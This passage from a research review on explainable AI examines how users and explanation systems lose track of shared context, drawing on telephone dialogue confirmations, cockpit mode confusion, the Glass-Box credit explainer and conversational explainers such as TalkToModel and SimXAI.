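| Corrected the information | 72.6% | 92.3% |
| Said nothing | 2.6% | 10.3% |

Replies to correct confirmations averaged 1.68 words for explicit questions and 3.21 for implicit ones, and errors roughly doubled both lengths. Callers who heard a wrong implicit confirmation usually corrected it, but few said "no", so a system listening for that word would have missed most of their objections. Wrong implicit confirmations were also less efficient, because callers supplied the new information the system had asked for in only 36.5% of replies, compared with 53.6% when the confirmation was correct.

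Krahmer and colleagues then trained a program to detect errors from features of the question and reply. It was right in 96.9% of cases, compared with 68.2% for always guessing "no error". People had labelled the features by hand, so a working system would probably do worse.

The 92.3% figure is not a reliable measure of how often callers notice wrong implicit confirmations. The main analysis left out 44 pairs, some of them because the caller had accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose, so it excludes some of the cases in which the caller missed an error. The callers could also check the confirmations easily, because they knew where they wanted to go and heard the system name somewhere else. A loan applicant could check an income just as easily if the answer stated it.

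McRoy and Hirst (1993) describe a woman who tried to leave a message for someone called Eve with an experimental speech system. The system failed to understand three of her replies, but its responses were consistent with what she thought was happening, and she ended up believing that it had recorded her message. It had explicitly asked whether she wanted to leave one, but never made clear that it had not understood what she said next.

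### Modes that change by themselves

An airliner's flight management system can fly most of a route automatically. Pilots enter targets, such as an altitude or a speed, and select a mode, which determines how the system pursues those targets. Labels on a cockpit display show the active modes. A simple device such as a word processor changes mode only when somebody operates it. But a flight management system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target or needs protection from an unsafe condition, as Sarter and Woods (1993) explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. If a pilot selects too steep a climb, for example, the airspeed may leave its target range. The system then stops holding the chosen rate of climb and switches to a mode that maintains a safe speed, so the rate of climb can change dramatically without anyone touching the controls.

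Mode confusion occurs when a pilot thinks the system is in one mode but it is in another. This is a form of divergence, although Sarter and Woods don't draw the comparison with explanations. The resemblance is especially close in one aircraft they describe, where a number on the display was as ambiguous as the loan explainer's bare "approved". Pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees, and pilots had to check the mode label to tell which it was.

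Sarter and Woods sent questionnaires to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots and received 135 replies. These included 28 reports of surprise at mode changes the pilots had not commanded, and 38 reports about how the system calculated and followed a vertical path. But a survey is a poor way to count missed changes, because pilots can only report the ones they eventually discovered.

The researchers therefore tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Before takeoff, the experimenters asked how they would abort at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards takeoff power, so pilots have to disconnect it or the throttles will advance again after they pull them back. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Only five correctly predicted both main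 mode labels that would appear during the takeoff run. Some pilots might have reacted better in a real emergency than they did when answering questions, but the results suggest that many did not know what the automation would be doing.

During the approach to San Francisco, the experimenters simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the corresponding indications disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it. This is good evidence that people can look at a display and miss an important change, particularly when something disappears from it. However, Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, and the change was a lost signal rather than a mode change.

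Pilots also sometimes thought a change had happened when it had not. Seven of the 20 entered new targets at some point but forgot to engage a mode that would act on them, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would have understood a new target as an instruction to go there.

### Why a label was not enough

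Pilots have too much to do to watch the mode labels continuously, so they need to anticipate changes and look at the right moment. After giving a command, they know when to check that it worked, but a change triggered by the aircraft's speed gives them no such cue. People are therefore most likely to miss changes they did not cause. Sarter and Woods did not compare how often pilots missed each kind of change, so this claim is based on the pilots' reports and on how they direct their attention.

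A change can also be a side effect of something the pilot did deliberately. Sarter and Woods discuss the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. In that phase of flight, the selection also activated a mode called "open descent", which put the engines at idle and ignored the altitude limits programmed earlier. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not expect a mode change and so may not have been watching the labels. Attention therefore depends on whether the person expected the change, even if their own action triggered it.

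The loan applicant is in a similar position, since they never asked for the explainer's record to change. If the screen had a status line reading "Income: 40,000", the applicant would have had little reason to look at it before asking about one loan. Even if they had looked, they would have needed to know that it applied to the next answer. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* distinguishes between misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what it is doing and being unable to predict what it will do next. A label directly helps only with the first problem.

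Better knowledge of the system is therefore part of the remedy, but pilots may not realise what they don't know. One participant told Sarter and Woods afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Others could recite how the automation worked but did not apply that knowledge during the flight. In *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a later review of about twenty years of research, Sarter still lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes of mode errors.

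Sarter and Woods recommended having fewer and simpler modes where possible, signalling changes by sound or touch because pilots' eyes are often busy, and displaying what the system had done and was likely to do next. They were wary of a system that questioned the pilot's inputs, because it would interrupt at the wrong times unless it could assess the situation well. They also considered requiring every member of the team, human and machine, to agree to each input before it took effect. This might help everyone keep track of the mode, but they thought it would defeat automation's purpose of reducing the pilots' workload. An explainer that asked permission before every hypothetical case would be tiresome for the same reason. Stating the income at the start of the answer would take less effort and put it where the applicant was already looking.

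## The requirement called contextfulness, 2019–2020

The spread of machine learning in the 2010s revived research on explanation, but most of the new explainers gave one fixed explanation and did not let users ask questions. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, computer scientists at the University of Bristol, built one that did. In two articles published in 2020, they set out what explainers should do, and both articles include a requirement called "contextfullness" (their spelling). In one article, the requirement concerns how far an explanation generalises from one case to others. The other also covers changes in context during a conversation.

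### Stating where an explanation holds

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) collected the properties that other researchers had wanted explainers to have. They proposed that every explanation method should come with a fact sheet describing what the method can explain, how people operate it, how usable its explanations are, what information it might leak and how it has been tested. Contextfulness, labelled U3, is the third of eleven usability requirements.

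Contextfulness addresses a concern about the second requirement, completeness, which is how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it. People tend to apply what they learn about one case to similar cases. If an explanation does not generalise well, Sokol and Flach recommend framing it in a context. The explainer should state all the conditions needed for the explanation to hold, point out its oddities and describe how the case resembles others. Users can then judge whether the explanation applies to one case, a group of cases or the whole model. Sokol and Flach also include the relative importance of each factor in contextfulness, because the order of the conditions in a rule rarely shows which matters most.

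They filled in a sample sheet for LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near that case. They wrote "Not applicable" under contextfulness, because LIME's explanations do not generalise beyond the case being explained. This seems to be a mistake by their own definition, which includes telling the user that a local explanation is local. A line under LIME's chart reading "These weights hold for this applicant only" would have partly met the requirement.

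### Measuring coverage

Sokol and Flach offer one way to put a number on contextfulness, which they call representativeness. It is the number of cases in a data set that a single explanation covers. Under completeness they give what is nearly the same measure as a fraction:

coverage(*E*) = cases to which *E* applies / all cases in the data set

The lender from the loan example approves anyone who earns at least 40,000. Anyone who earns less must be at least 30 and have no more than one loan. Suppose the data set contains 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 earn less than 40,000. Of these, 200 are under 30, including 80 with more than one loan. The other 400 are 30 or older, and 150 of them have more than one loan. The lender therefore refuses 200 + 150 = 350 people. A 27-year-old who earns 35,000 and has two loans could receive any of the explanations below.

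| Explanation of the refusal | Applicants covered | Coverage | Share of those covered who were refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under 40,000 | 600 | 60% | 58% |
| Income under 40,000 and age under 30 | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Income under 40,000 and more than one loan | 230 | 23% | 100% |

Choosing by coverage alone favours the vaguest explanation, which would mislead 250 of the 600 people it covers. The share in the last column is called precision in research on Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably reach a set level of precision. If that level were 95% and precision were measured on these 1,000 applicants, the 27-year-old would get the rule about loans. Users can't tell from a rule's stated scope what happens outside it, so an applicant who took this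 accurate rule as advice would pay off a loan and then be refused again because of their age.

Precision also requires a way to tell which cases an explanation applies to. This is easy for a rule that lists its conditions, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out, and harder for a chart of weights. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on Anchors, compared such rules with LIME's linear explanations on two data sets, one of them on hospital readmissions. The rules were more precise at every level of coverage. The experiments simulated their users, so the result applies to people only if they use the rules exactly as written.

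Coverage is more useful to someone choosing between explainers than to someone receiving an explanation. It depends on the data set, so the rule about age would have low coverage for a lender with few young customers, even if the lender made the same decisions. A 29-year-old who hears that an explanation covers 20% of applicants still can't tell whether it covers them without knowing its conditions.

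### Context that changes during a conversation

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, extend the requirement to dialogue. They observe that people communicate efficiently because they share background knowledge, which a person and a machine often lack. Users make assumptions that seem too mundane to mention, such as the context of a follow-up question. With a machine, the context and its changes can be more subtle, so the explainer's internal state and the user's mental model may diverge. Sokol and Flach propose grounding explanations explicitly in a context at certain stages, such as whenever the context shifts, so that users can update their assumptions. They say this will solve only part of the problem.

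Sokol and Flach use "grounding" to mean tying an explanation to a context, whereas Clark and Schaefer used it to mean establishing that the listener has understood. An explainer could therefore meet Sokol and Flach's requirement by announcing a change of context, even if the user didn't take it in.

The article also keeps the earlier meaning. Its example is an explanation that applies to any case with the same feature values, except that *x*₅ may be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7. Such a statement does not depend on a dialogue, and it helps keep users from applying an explanation to the wrong cases. Announcing a context shift helps prevent a different mistake, which is misunderstanding which case an answer is about.

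A full statement of scope can also do the work of announcing a change of context. "Anyone who earns at least 40,000 is approved, however many loans they have" is true of every applicant, so it can't mislead a user who has a different applicant in mind. But announcing a change of context doesn't replace a statement of scope. "Answers now concern an applicant who earns 40,000" identifies the case but doesn't indicate whether the next answer would also apply to someone who earns 39,000.

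### How Glass-Box answered questions

The dialogue version of the requirement came partly from building Glass-Box, a device that explained credit decisions aloud. It used a Google voice kit for hobbyists and displayed a transcript in a chat window. Its model was a decision tree trained on German credit data, a public data set of people labeled as good or bad credit risks.

Visitors played the part of a loan applicant. At first the device asked them for 13 personal details one at a time, which took too long, so Sokol and Flach printed cards for ten fictional applicants. Visitors scanned a code on a card and could then change the details by saying, for example, "I am 27 years old, not 45."

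*Glass-Box* (Sokol and Flach, 2018) describes how the program finds counterfactual explanations. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an applicant, ending at a leaf that holds the decision. The program describes each leaf by the results of the tests that lead to it. It then compares the applicant's leaf with every leaf that has the opposite decision and counts the differences. A test that appears on the path to only one of the two leaves is not counted. The leaves with the fewest differences give the shortest counterfactuals.

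Suppose the lender's tree tests income, then age, then loans. The 27-year-old fails the income and age tests and is refused before the tree tests loans. The leaf for people who earn at least 40,000 differs from the applicant's leaf in one test result, income. The leaf for lower earners who are at least 30 and have no more than one loan also differs in only one, age, because the applicant's path never included the loan test. But this applicant has two loans, so being 30 would not be enough. If the program only counted differing test results, it would treat the two leaves as equally close. It also has to check the applicant's details, or it would wrongly tell them, "Had you been 30, you would have been approved."

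Users could ask four main kinds of question. The program turned each "Why?" question into constraints on which features the counterfactual could or must change. With the lender's rule, these questions would work as follows.

| Question | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | Finds the shortest counterfactual | An income of 40,000 |
| "Why despite my income?" | Excludes changes to income | An age of 30 and one loan |
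| "Why given my loans?" | Requires a change to loans | An age of 30 and one loan |
| "What if I had one loan?" | Classifies the altered applicant | Refused at 35,000, approved at 40,000 |

Users could combine "given" and "despite" in one question. If they repeated a question, Glass-Box moved on to longer counterfactuals and told them when it had no more. They could also ask, "Is the decision fair?" The program looked for a counterfactual that changed a protected attribute, such as age or gender, and reported unfair treatment if it found one.

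Many people would misread "Why given my loans?" as "assuming my loans stay as they are". Sokol and Flach's terms changed in a similar way. In 2018 a "partially-fixed" counterfactual left out a feature the user specified, but in 2020 it had to include that feature. A user who meant the first and got the second would receive advice about the feature they wanted to leave alone, though they would probably notice because the answer would mention loans.

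"What if?" questions were easier to misread, because they could apply either to the applicant on the card or to any of the hypothetical applicants that Glass-Box had offered as explanations. This ambiguity caused the misreading of "approved" in the loan example.

### When Glass-Box announced a change

Glass-Box kept a record of earlier turns, including how often the user had mentioned each feature, and used it to infer the user's interests. Sokol and Flach designed it to keep the same context without comment when a follow-up question did not change it, and to notify the user when the context did change. Their two examples of a change are a request for a new personalised explanation and an exchange that the device starts itself.

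The case for announcing a change is strongest when the device initiates it. Sarter and Woods argued that pilots are most likely to miss changes they did not cause, and a Glass-Box user would have had no particular reason to expect such a change when it happened.

A user who requests a new explanation already knows that something has changed, but may not know how long the change lasts. Suppose they ask "Why despite my income?" and then just "Why?" The second question may or may not still exclude income. The first answer would settle this if it included "I will leave out income until you tell me otherwise", but not if it only repeated "leaving out your income".

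The rule is weakest for "What if?" questions. The user initiates them, and they may not appear to change the context. Glass-Box would then keep using whichever applicant was on record without saying so. To avoid a misreading, the program would have to treat the choice of applicant as part of the context and mention it whenever more than one applicant was available.

Sokol and Flach print a sample conversation in which the user asks how to get the loan, disregarding income and employment type. This is a request for a new personalised explanation, so the rule calls for an announcement, but the reply is only that the user has two loans and would get this one if they had paid them back. The omission is harmless here because the user has just stated the conditions and the reply respects them.

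Sokol and Flach also wanted users to be able to reverse any action that affects the explainer's internal state. This would help a user who had entered a hypothetical case by accident, but only once they noticed the mistake.

### What 17 people thought of it

Sokol and Flach demonstrated Glass-Box at an AI conference in 2018 and at a public research festival, where visitors included pupils from local schools. They collected informal feedback from six experts and 11 festival visitors. All of them had shown an interest in the device and agreed to describe their experience, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most people.

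Most users enjoyed asking questions aloud, though some found the synthetic voice "slow", "unnatural" and "clunky", and several turned it off and read the answers instead. Many were satisfied with the explanations and said the personalised ones gave them information that the default one had not. The most common worry was that they could not argue with the device or persuade it that a decision was wrong. Some disliked its standard reply to anything it could not handle, "I cannot help you with this query."

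None of this shows whether announcing a context shift helps. Sokol and Flach did not compare Glass-Box with a version that did not announce context shifts, and they did not ask users which applicant they thought an answer was about. In 2018 they had planned a questionnaire study at the conference, but the 2020 article reports only the informal feedback. The study would have compared their counterfactuals with the decision tree itself, so it would not have tested announcements either.

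Sokol and Flach told users beforehand that the explanations did not extend to other applicants, but observed that users still tended to apply them to similar people. They did not count how often this happened, but the observation suggests that a single warning at the start may not be enough. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study involving Sokol, tested guidance on the scope of explanations.

Sokol and Flach gave the warning because a decision tree does not represent the causes of what it predicts. That is a good reason not to conclude that paying off a loan makes somebody more likely to repay the next one. It is a weaker reason not to draw conclusions about the model's decisions, since every applicant who reaches the same leaf gets the same decision. Glass-Box could have read that leaf's conditions from the tree and told users exactly which other applicants would get the same result.

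### The cost in length

Some of Glass-Box's answers turned into what Sokol and Flach call a long "monologue". In most of these cases, the device was repeating the conditions the user had set, to make sure that it and the user were using the same ones. This attempt to maintain a shared context conflicted with another usability requirement, parsimony, which is that explanations should be as short as possible but no shorter than necessary.

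Sokol and Flach connect several of their requirements with the maxims for cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975. They link parsimony to the maxim of quantity, under which speakers should give no more information than necessary, and contextfulness to the maxim of manner, under which they should be clear and avoid ambiguity. Neither maxim settles how much an explainer should repeat, because quantity also requires giving enough information and manner also requires being brief. Repeating a condition is necessary only if the user doesn't already have it in mind, and the explainer usually can't tell whether they do.

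The amount of repetition grows quickly if conditions accumulate. Suppose a user adds one condition on each turn and all of them stay in force. After ten turns, an explainer that repeats every condition in every answer will have stated 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 conditions, while one that states only the new condition each time will have stated ten. The shorter approach relies on the user remembering the earlier conditions. An explainer could instead state each new condition once and repeat the full list only before an answer that the user might act on.

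Repeating a condition was more useful in Glass-Box than it would be in a text interface, because the device could mishear it. Someone reading the chat window could check the transcript, so repetition there would mainly help if they had forgotten the condition or the program had interpreted it differently.

Long answers also make changes harder to spot. When discussing how to test explainers, Sokol and Flach mention change blindness, people's failure to notice all the changes in what they see. They suggest highlighting the difference between two explanations. The same technique could help with a repeated list of conditions. If nine conditions are unchanged and the income has gone from 35,000 to 40,000, the income should stand out.

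Another drawback of stating the scope of an explanation is that it reveals how the model works. "Had you been older than 25" reveals a threshold in the tree, and somebody who asks enough questions could reconstruct the whole tree. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of explanations that untrusted users can request, or replacing exact figures with phrases such as "slightly older". But a vague phrase would defeat the purpose of stating the scope, because a 24-year-old user could not tell whether the explanation applied to them.

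### Explanations as commitments

Sokol and Flach's rule requires the explainer to recognise a context shift but gives no general method for doing so. Some later work in logic offers a partial one. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, treat an explanation as a provisional commitment about how the model will handle other inputs. If a user has received the explanations *E*₀, …, *E*ₙ, they write

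(*E*₀, …, *E*ₙ) ⊨ (*x*, *y*)

to mean that these explanations commit the system to output *y* for input *x*. The symbol ⊨ is meant to capture what a user would reasonably infer.

In their example, the inputs have two numerical features, *f* and *g*. The user asks about *f* = 5, *g* = 0. The system returns 1 and explains that the output is 1 whenever *f* > 0. The user then tries *f* = 20, *g* = 5. The first explanation implies an output of 1, but the system returns 0 and explains that the output is 0 whenever *f* > 10 and *g* > 3.

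If both rules apply without exception, they contradict each other. Paulino-Passos and Toni suggest that the more specific rule should override the other. Every input with *f* > 10 and *g* > 3 also has *f* > 0, so the later rule is more specific and applies to those inputs, while the user keeps the original rule for all others. This reasoning is called non-monotonic because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

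A change can be more surprising when the user has predicted the output correctly. Suppose the second output had been 1, as the user expected, but with a more detailed explanation: when *f* > 10, the output is 1 if *g* is positive and 0 otherwise. The user must now change their prediction for *f* = 20, *g* = −10 from 1 to 0. This violates cautious monotonicity, the property that confirming one expectation should not overturn another. Paulino-Passos and Toni think violations may make an explainer seem less plausible or less comfortable to use. Announcing the change would be particularly useful here, because a user who has just received the output they predicted has little reason to read the explanation closely.

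Paulino-Passos and Toni, in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning*, apply the idea to counterfactual explanations of credit decisions. A system approves a 50-year-old who earns £50,000 and explains that it would refuse someone aged 75 who earned £43,000. A user may assume that no smaller change would reverse the decision, and so expect the system to approve anyone in between, such as a 65-year-old who earns £45,000. But when the user asks, the system refuses that person and explains that it would approve someone aged 59 who earned £43,000. The contradiction is again removed if the narrower explanation takes precedence.

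Users would have to remember both explanations and compare their ranges to work this out themselves. An explainer that stored its past explanations could do it for them. Before each answer, it could check whether the new output conflicts with what an earlier explanation implied and, if so, add, "My earlier explanation suggested that this person would be approved. It does not apply here." This rule would make clear when to add the note and would leave other answers unchanged.

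The check relies on a good account of what users infer from explanations, and Paulino-Passos and Toni leave that account open for each application. They did not test any of these properties with users. The check would also miss the mistake if a user thought answers about two different applicants were about the same person, because those answers can be consistent with each other.

Another option is to give only explanations that will never need correcting. Paulino-Passos and Toni examine a classifier that decides new cases by weighing past cases for and against each outcome, and explains each decision with a tree of those past cases. They prove that if their method can adapt the tree to a second new case, the resulting decision is also correct. The method cannot adapt the tree to every new case, so the user would need to know when it can.

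### Revising an explanation after feedback

Explanations may also need to change because of what users say. Rago and Martinez's *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* uses belief change theory, which studies how to add new information to a set of beliefs without creating contradictions or discarding more than necessary. In their paper, the existing beliefs are rules that record a classifier's known decisions and the explanations drawn from them, and the new information is a rule that a user offers as feedback.

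The weight given to feedback depends on the setting. When a developer is debugging a model, the feedback takes priority. When a small group of experts is evaluating one, existing rules and feedback have similar weight, and either may be changed. Once many people use a model, the existing rules take priority. Suppose the explainer has the rule "Anyone under 30 who earns less than 40,000 is refused", and a user offers the rule "Anyone with no loans is approved". The two conflict over young, low-paid applicants with no loans. During development, the explainer might narrow its own rule to people with at least one loan. After deployment, it might accept the user's rule only for people who are at least 30 or earn at least 40,000.

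These revisions change the explainer's rules but not the classifier. After enough feedback, the rules could stop matching the classifier that makes the lending decisions. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring this drift and using it as a sign that the classifier needs retraining. Until it is retrained, a user could receive an explanation that agrees with everything they have said but is wrong about the classifier.

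Revising a rule also affects people who have already heard it. An applicant who learned last month that everyone under 30 on a low income is refused would not know that the explainer had since narrowed the rule. Rago and Martinez mention that explanations could be protected from revision once users have received them. This would keep old explanations in force, but it would mean rejecting some feedback that might be correct. The alternative is to revise the rule and tell those users, which requires a record of the explanations each user received.

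People may revise their beliefs more extensively than belief change theory favours. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave participants everyday statements followed by a fact that conflicted with them. In one experiment, 60 people also received an explanation of the conflict, attributed to a trustworthy source. In 85.5% of classifiable responses, people changed a general rule or more than two statements, rather than just a particular fact. The researchers call these revisions non-minimal because a general rule contains more information than a single fact. However, the explanations described exceptions to the rules, which strongly suggested changing the rules. Also, under standard theory, dropping one rule is no larger a change than dropping one fact.

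A further experiment with 60 other people avoided some of this difficulty by replacing each general rule with four specific instances and counting the changes. In 67.2% of classifiable responses, people changed more statements than they needed to. On the simplest problems, where one change was enough, they made 2.14 on average. The instances still came from the same rule, so learning of an exception gave people some reason to doubt the others too. Users of an explainer might react similarly. If it tells them that its rule about under-30s does not apply to applicants with no loans, users may stop relying on the rule for applicants with two loans, unless it adds that the rule still applies to those applicants.

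## Conversational explainers that carry context between turns, 2022–2026

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used explanation methods such as LIME at work. Of the 26, 24 disliked not being able to ask follow-up questions interactively, and 23 wanted a system that preserves context and supports such questions. Interactive dialogue was brought up by 24 participants before the interviewers asked about it. But the interviews only show what people thought they would like, and regular users of these tools may have different needs from a loan applicant.

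Lakkaraju and colleagues turned these wishes into five design principles. The fifth, considering context, means interpreting each question in light of earlier questions and replies. This helps the explainer follow the user but does not require it to tell the user which context it is using, so it covers only half of contextfulness. Over the next four years, most work on conversational explainers, which users can question in natural language over several turns, focused on helping the explainer follow the user.

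### Questions as small programs

Three of the same researchers helped to build TalkToModel, which answers typed questions about models that make predictions from tables of data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it works. A language model translates the question into a short program made of standard operations. TalkToModel runs the program and puts the results into a template written for each operation. For example, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes:

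`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`

Here `filter` selects a group of people, and `topk` lists the features that matter most to the model's predictions for that group.

The language model receives only the current question, so it can't determine who "them" refers to in "what do you predict for them?" When a question doesn't name a group, the model includes the operation `prev_filter` in the program, and TalkToModel looks back through the conversation for the last group. Another operation, `prev_operation`, recovers the last analysis for questions like "Now show me for people predicted incorrectly", which name a group but not what to show.

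TalkToModel can search back several turns. Suppose a user asks about patients over 30, then about those of them with a body mass index (BMI) above 40, and then how accurate the model is "for them". The program for the third question calls `prev_filter`, which leads to the program for the second. That program also contains `prev_filter`, so TalkToModel looks back again and selects the patients who are over 30 and have a BMI above 40.

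This record is simpler than the text plans that PEA stored, which included the purpose of each part of an explanation. It is enough to find a group the user might mean, but not to choose between two. `prev_filter` returns the most recent group even if an earlier one would fit the question better.

### One conversation, turn by turn

Slack and colleagues print a conversation about a model that predicts diabetes. The user is less and less explicit about which patients they mean.

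| What the user asks | How they identify the patients | Main result | Context restated in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model predict, and what if BMI rose by 10? | "patients older than 30" | Diabetes for 53.2%, rising to 69.9% | Age over 30, then age over 30 with BMI up by 10 |
| How important is BMI? | "the over thirty group" | Average rank of 2.86 among 8 features | Age over 30 |
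| Which two features matter more than BMI? | "these people" | Glucose and a family-history score | Age over 30 |
| What types of patients does the model get wrong? | "here" | Three rules describing its errors | Age over 30 |

Restating the group is most useful in the last reply, because "here" could mean among the over-30s or in the data as a whole. The reply begins "For data with age greater than 30.0", so a user who meant everyone would know to ask again. The telephone systems' implicit confirmations worked similarly.

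The third reply also restates the analysis. The user asked which two features matter more than BMI, but the reply lists the "top 2 most important features". The two lists would differ if BMI were in the top two. Its average rank of 2.86 suggests it came third, so the substitution probably did no harm, and the reply's wording let the user see it.

The second reply handles a change of context less well. The first turn ended with every patient's BMI raised by 10. The second reply goes back to their actual BMI, and the only sign of this is that it no longer mentions the increase. Most users would probably assume that the increase had ended. But people can be slow to notice that something has disappeared, as some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied were, so a missing phrase is a weak signal. A short phrase such as "using patients' actual BMI again" would announce the change.

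### Fluent answers to the wrong question

Restating was especially important in TalkToModel because its translations were often wrong. Slack and colleagues tested them on questions that crowd workers had reworded, and counted a translation as correct only if the whole program matched. Their best model, a version of T5 Large trained for the task, scored 63.5% on questions about credit risk, 66.4% on reoffending and 76.8% on diabetes. On questions that needed a combination of operations not in the training examples, it scored only 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%, respectively. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

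TalkToModel also restricted the language model to writing valid programs. This stopped bad translations from causing crashes, but a user whose question had been misread could still get a fluent answer.

*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks TalkToModel, "What if the glucose was 50?" and is told that the patient probably doesn't have diabetes. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel keeps glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105 and predicts diabetes. With glucose at 105 and BMI unchanged, the model would still have predicted no diabetes.

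This resembles the loan applicant's misunderstanding, but here the reply states both values, so an attentive user can see the mistake, especially since a BMI of 105 is barely believable. If the reply had said only "likely to have diabetes", it would have looked like a reasonable result of raising the patient's glucose.

Other systems failed more openly. Nils Feldhus and colleagues built InterroLang in 2023 to answer questions about language-processing models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it extended TalkToModel's design with ways to resolve references and ask for clarification. In their example, a user gets a prediction for one case and asks how to change that case to get a different prediction. InterroLang replies that this is probably outside its expertise. XAgent, another system from 2023, answers a bare "Why?" by asking which of several questions the user meant. Both replies delay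 the user without leaving them with a false belief. Nguyen and colleagues chose these examples to show where their own system does better, so the examples don't indicate how often each kind of failure happens.

Slack and colleagues' user study was unlikely to expose such problems. They asked 45 health workers and 13 people with training in machine learning to answer questions using TalkToModel and a conventional dashboard. The health workers correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66.1% of those they completed with the dashboard. But every question was self-contained, so participants could copy it without relying on an earlier turn. One question, for example, asked where age ranked among the features behind the prediction for patient 188.

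### Replacing the grammar with a language model

SimXAI, the system that Nguyen and colleagues built, keeps an existing explainer's methods and replaces everything between them and the user with a single language model. The language model can call 11 functions, including one that returns a prediction and one, `explain_what_if`, that shows the effect of changing a case. It handles each question as follows:

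1. Decide whether the question needs a function, and answer directly if it doesn't.
2. Choose a function and take its arguments from the question and the conversation.
3. If an argument is missing, search the conversation for it.
4. If the search fails, ask the user.
5. Run the function and write a reply based on the question, the conversation and the result.

The language model has access to the whole conversation, so it can use the meaning of earlier turns to work out that "it" in "What if it was 105?" is the glucose level. TalkToModel's translator had access only to the question itself.

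However, SimXAI asks the user only about missing arguments. In the loan example, `explain_what_if` takes the applicant to change as an argument. The conversation contains two applicants, the real one who earns 35,000 and the hypothetical one who earns 40,000. Once the search finds either one, the argument is no longer missing, so SimXAI doesn't ask. The language model may well pick the right applicant, but the procedure doesn't require it to compare the two.

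The procedure doesn't require the reply to identify the applicant either. TalkToModel's templates restate the group that the program used. SimXAI's language model writes its own replies. In the published example it mentions the glucose level, but it could also leave out the context or describe one it never passed to the function.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, describe a similar problem with a travel assistant that justifies a recommendation by citing the user's earlier remarks about travelling with a child and preferring the outdoors. The user can't tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or the assistant put the explanation together afterwards. Restating the context lets users check an answer only if both come from the same record.

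### Testing how SimXAI uses earlier turns

Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write eight conversations, four about a model that classifies the sentiment of texts and four about one that predicts heart rate. They judged whether SimXAI used earlier turns coherently when answering questions that depended on them. It did for 90.9% of these questions in the sentiment conversations and 94.7% in the heart-rate conversations.

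These are good results, but the test sets are very small. The sentiment set has 40 questions and the heart-rate set has 31, including some that don't depend on context. With at most 31 questions, a score of 94.7% must mean 18 out of 19, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 99%. This range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the questions were independent, and they come from only four conversations.

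SimXAI also chose the right function for 92.5% of the sentiment questions and 96% of the heart-rate questions. These figures can't be compared with TalkToModel's accuracy, which required the whole program to be right. They don't count mistakes that affect only a function's arguments, as mistakes about context often do. If SimXAI had taken "What if it was 105?" to be about BMI, it would still have scored a success, because `explain_what_if` was the right function.

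The stronger evidence comes from a study with 30 lay people. Each participant used the original TalkToModel and a version with SimXAI, in random order. Both versions had the same diabetes data, prediction model and explanation methods. Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions with each version, including follow-ups that referred to a feature only as "it".

| Measure | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
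|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 19 |
| "Unable to answer" | 24 | 24 |
| Chat turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Average rating for keeping track of context, out of 5 | 3.13 | 4.37 |

Participants using TalkToModel answered wrongly about four times as often as they said they could not answer. Some wrong answers may have been guesses, but many participants probably believed their answers were right, even though TalkToModel restates context in its replies. If so, restating context did not reliably alert them to a misreading.

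The improvement in accuracy is too large to be chance, but it is unclear how much came from better handling of context. SimXAI changed how the system interpreted questions, found missing information and worded its replies, and it used a larger language model. Nguyen and colleagues do not report separate results for follow-up questions. The health workers in the earlier study scored 91.8% with TalkToModel on self-contained questions about the same data, which suggests that follow-ups caused much of the trouble. However, the participants and the other questions also differed.

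### Does conversation help people understand a model?

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, recruited 200 lay people to learn how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the incomes of several people without help, then studied the model's predictions for similar people. One group received a report containing all the explanations, and the other chose questions from a menu and saw the answers in a chat window. Finally, both groups predicted the model's outputs for the people from the first stage.

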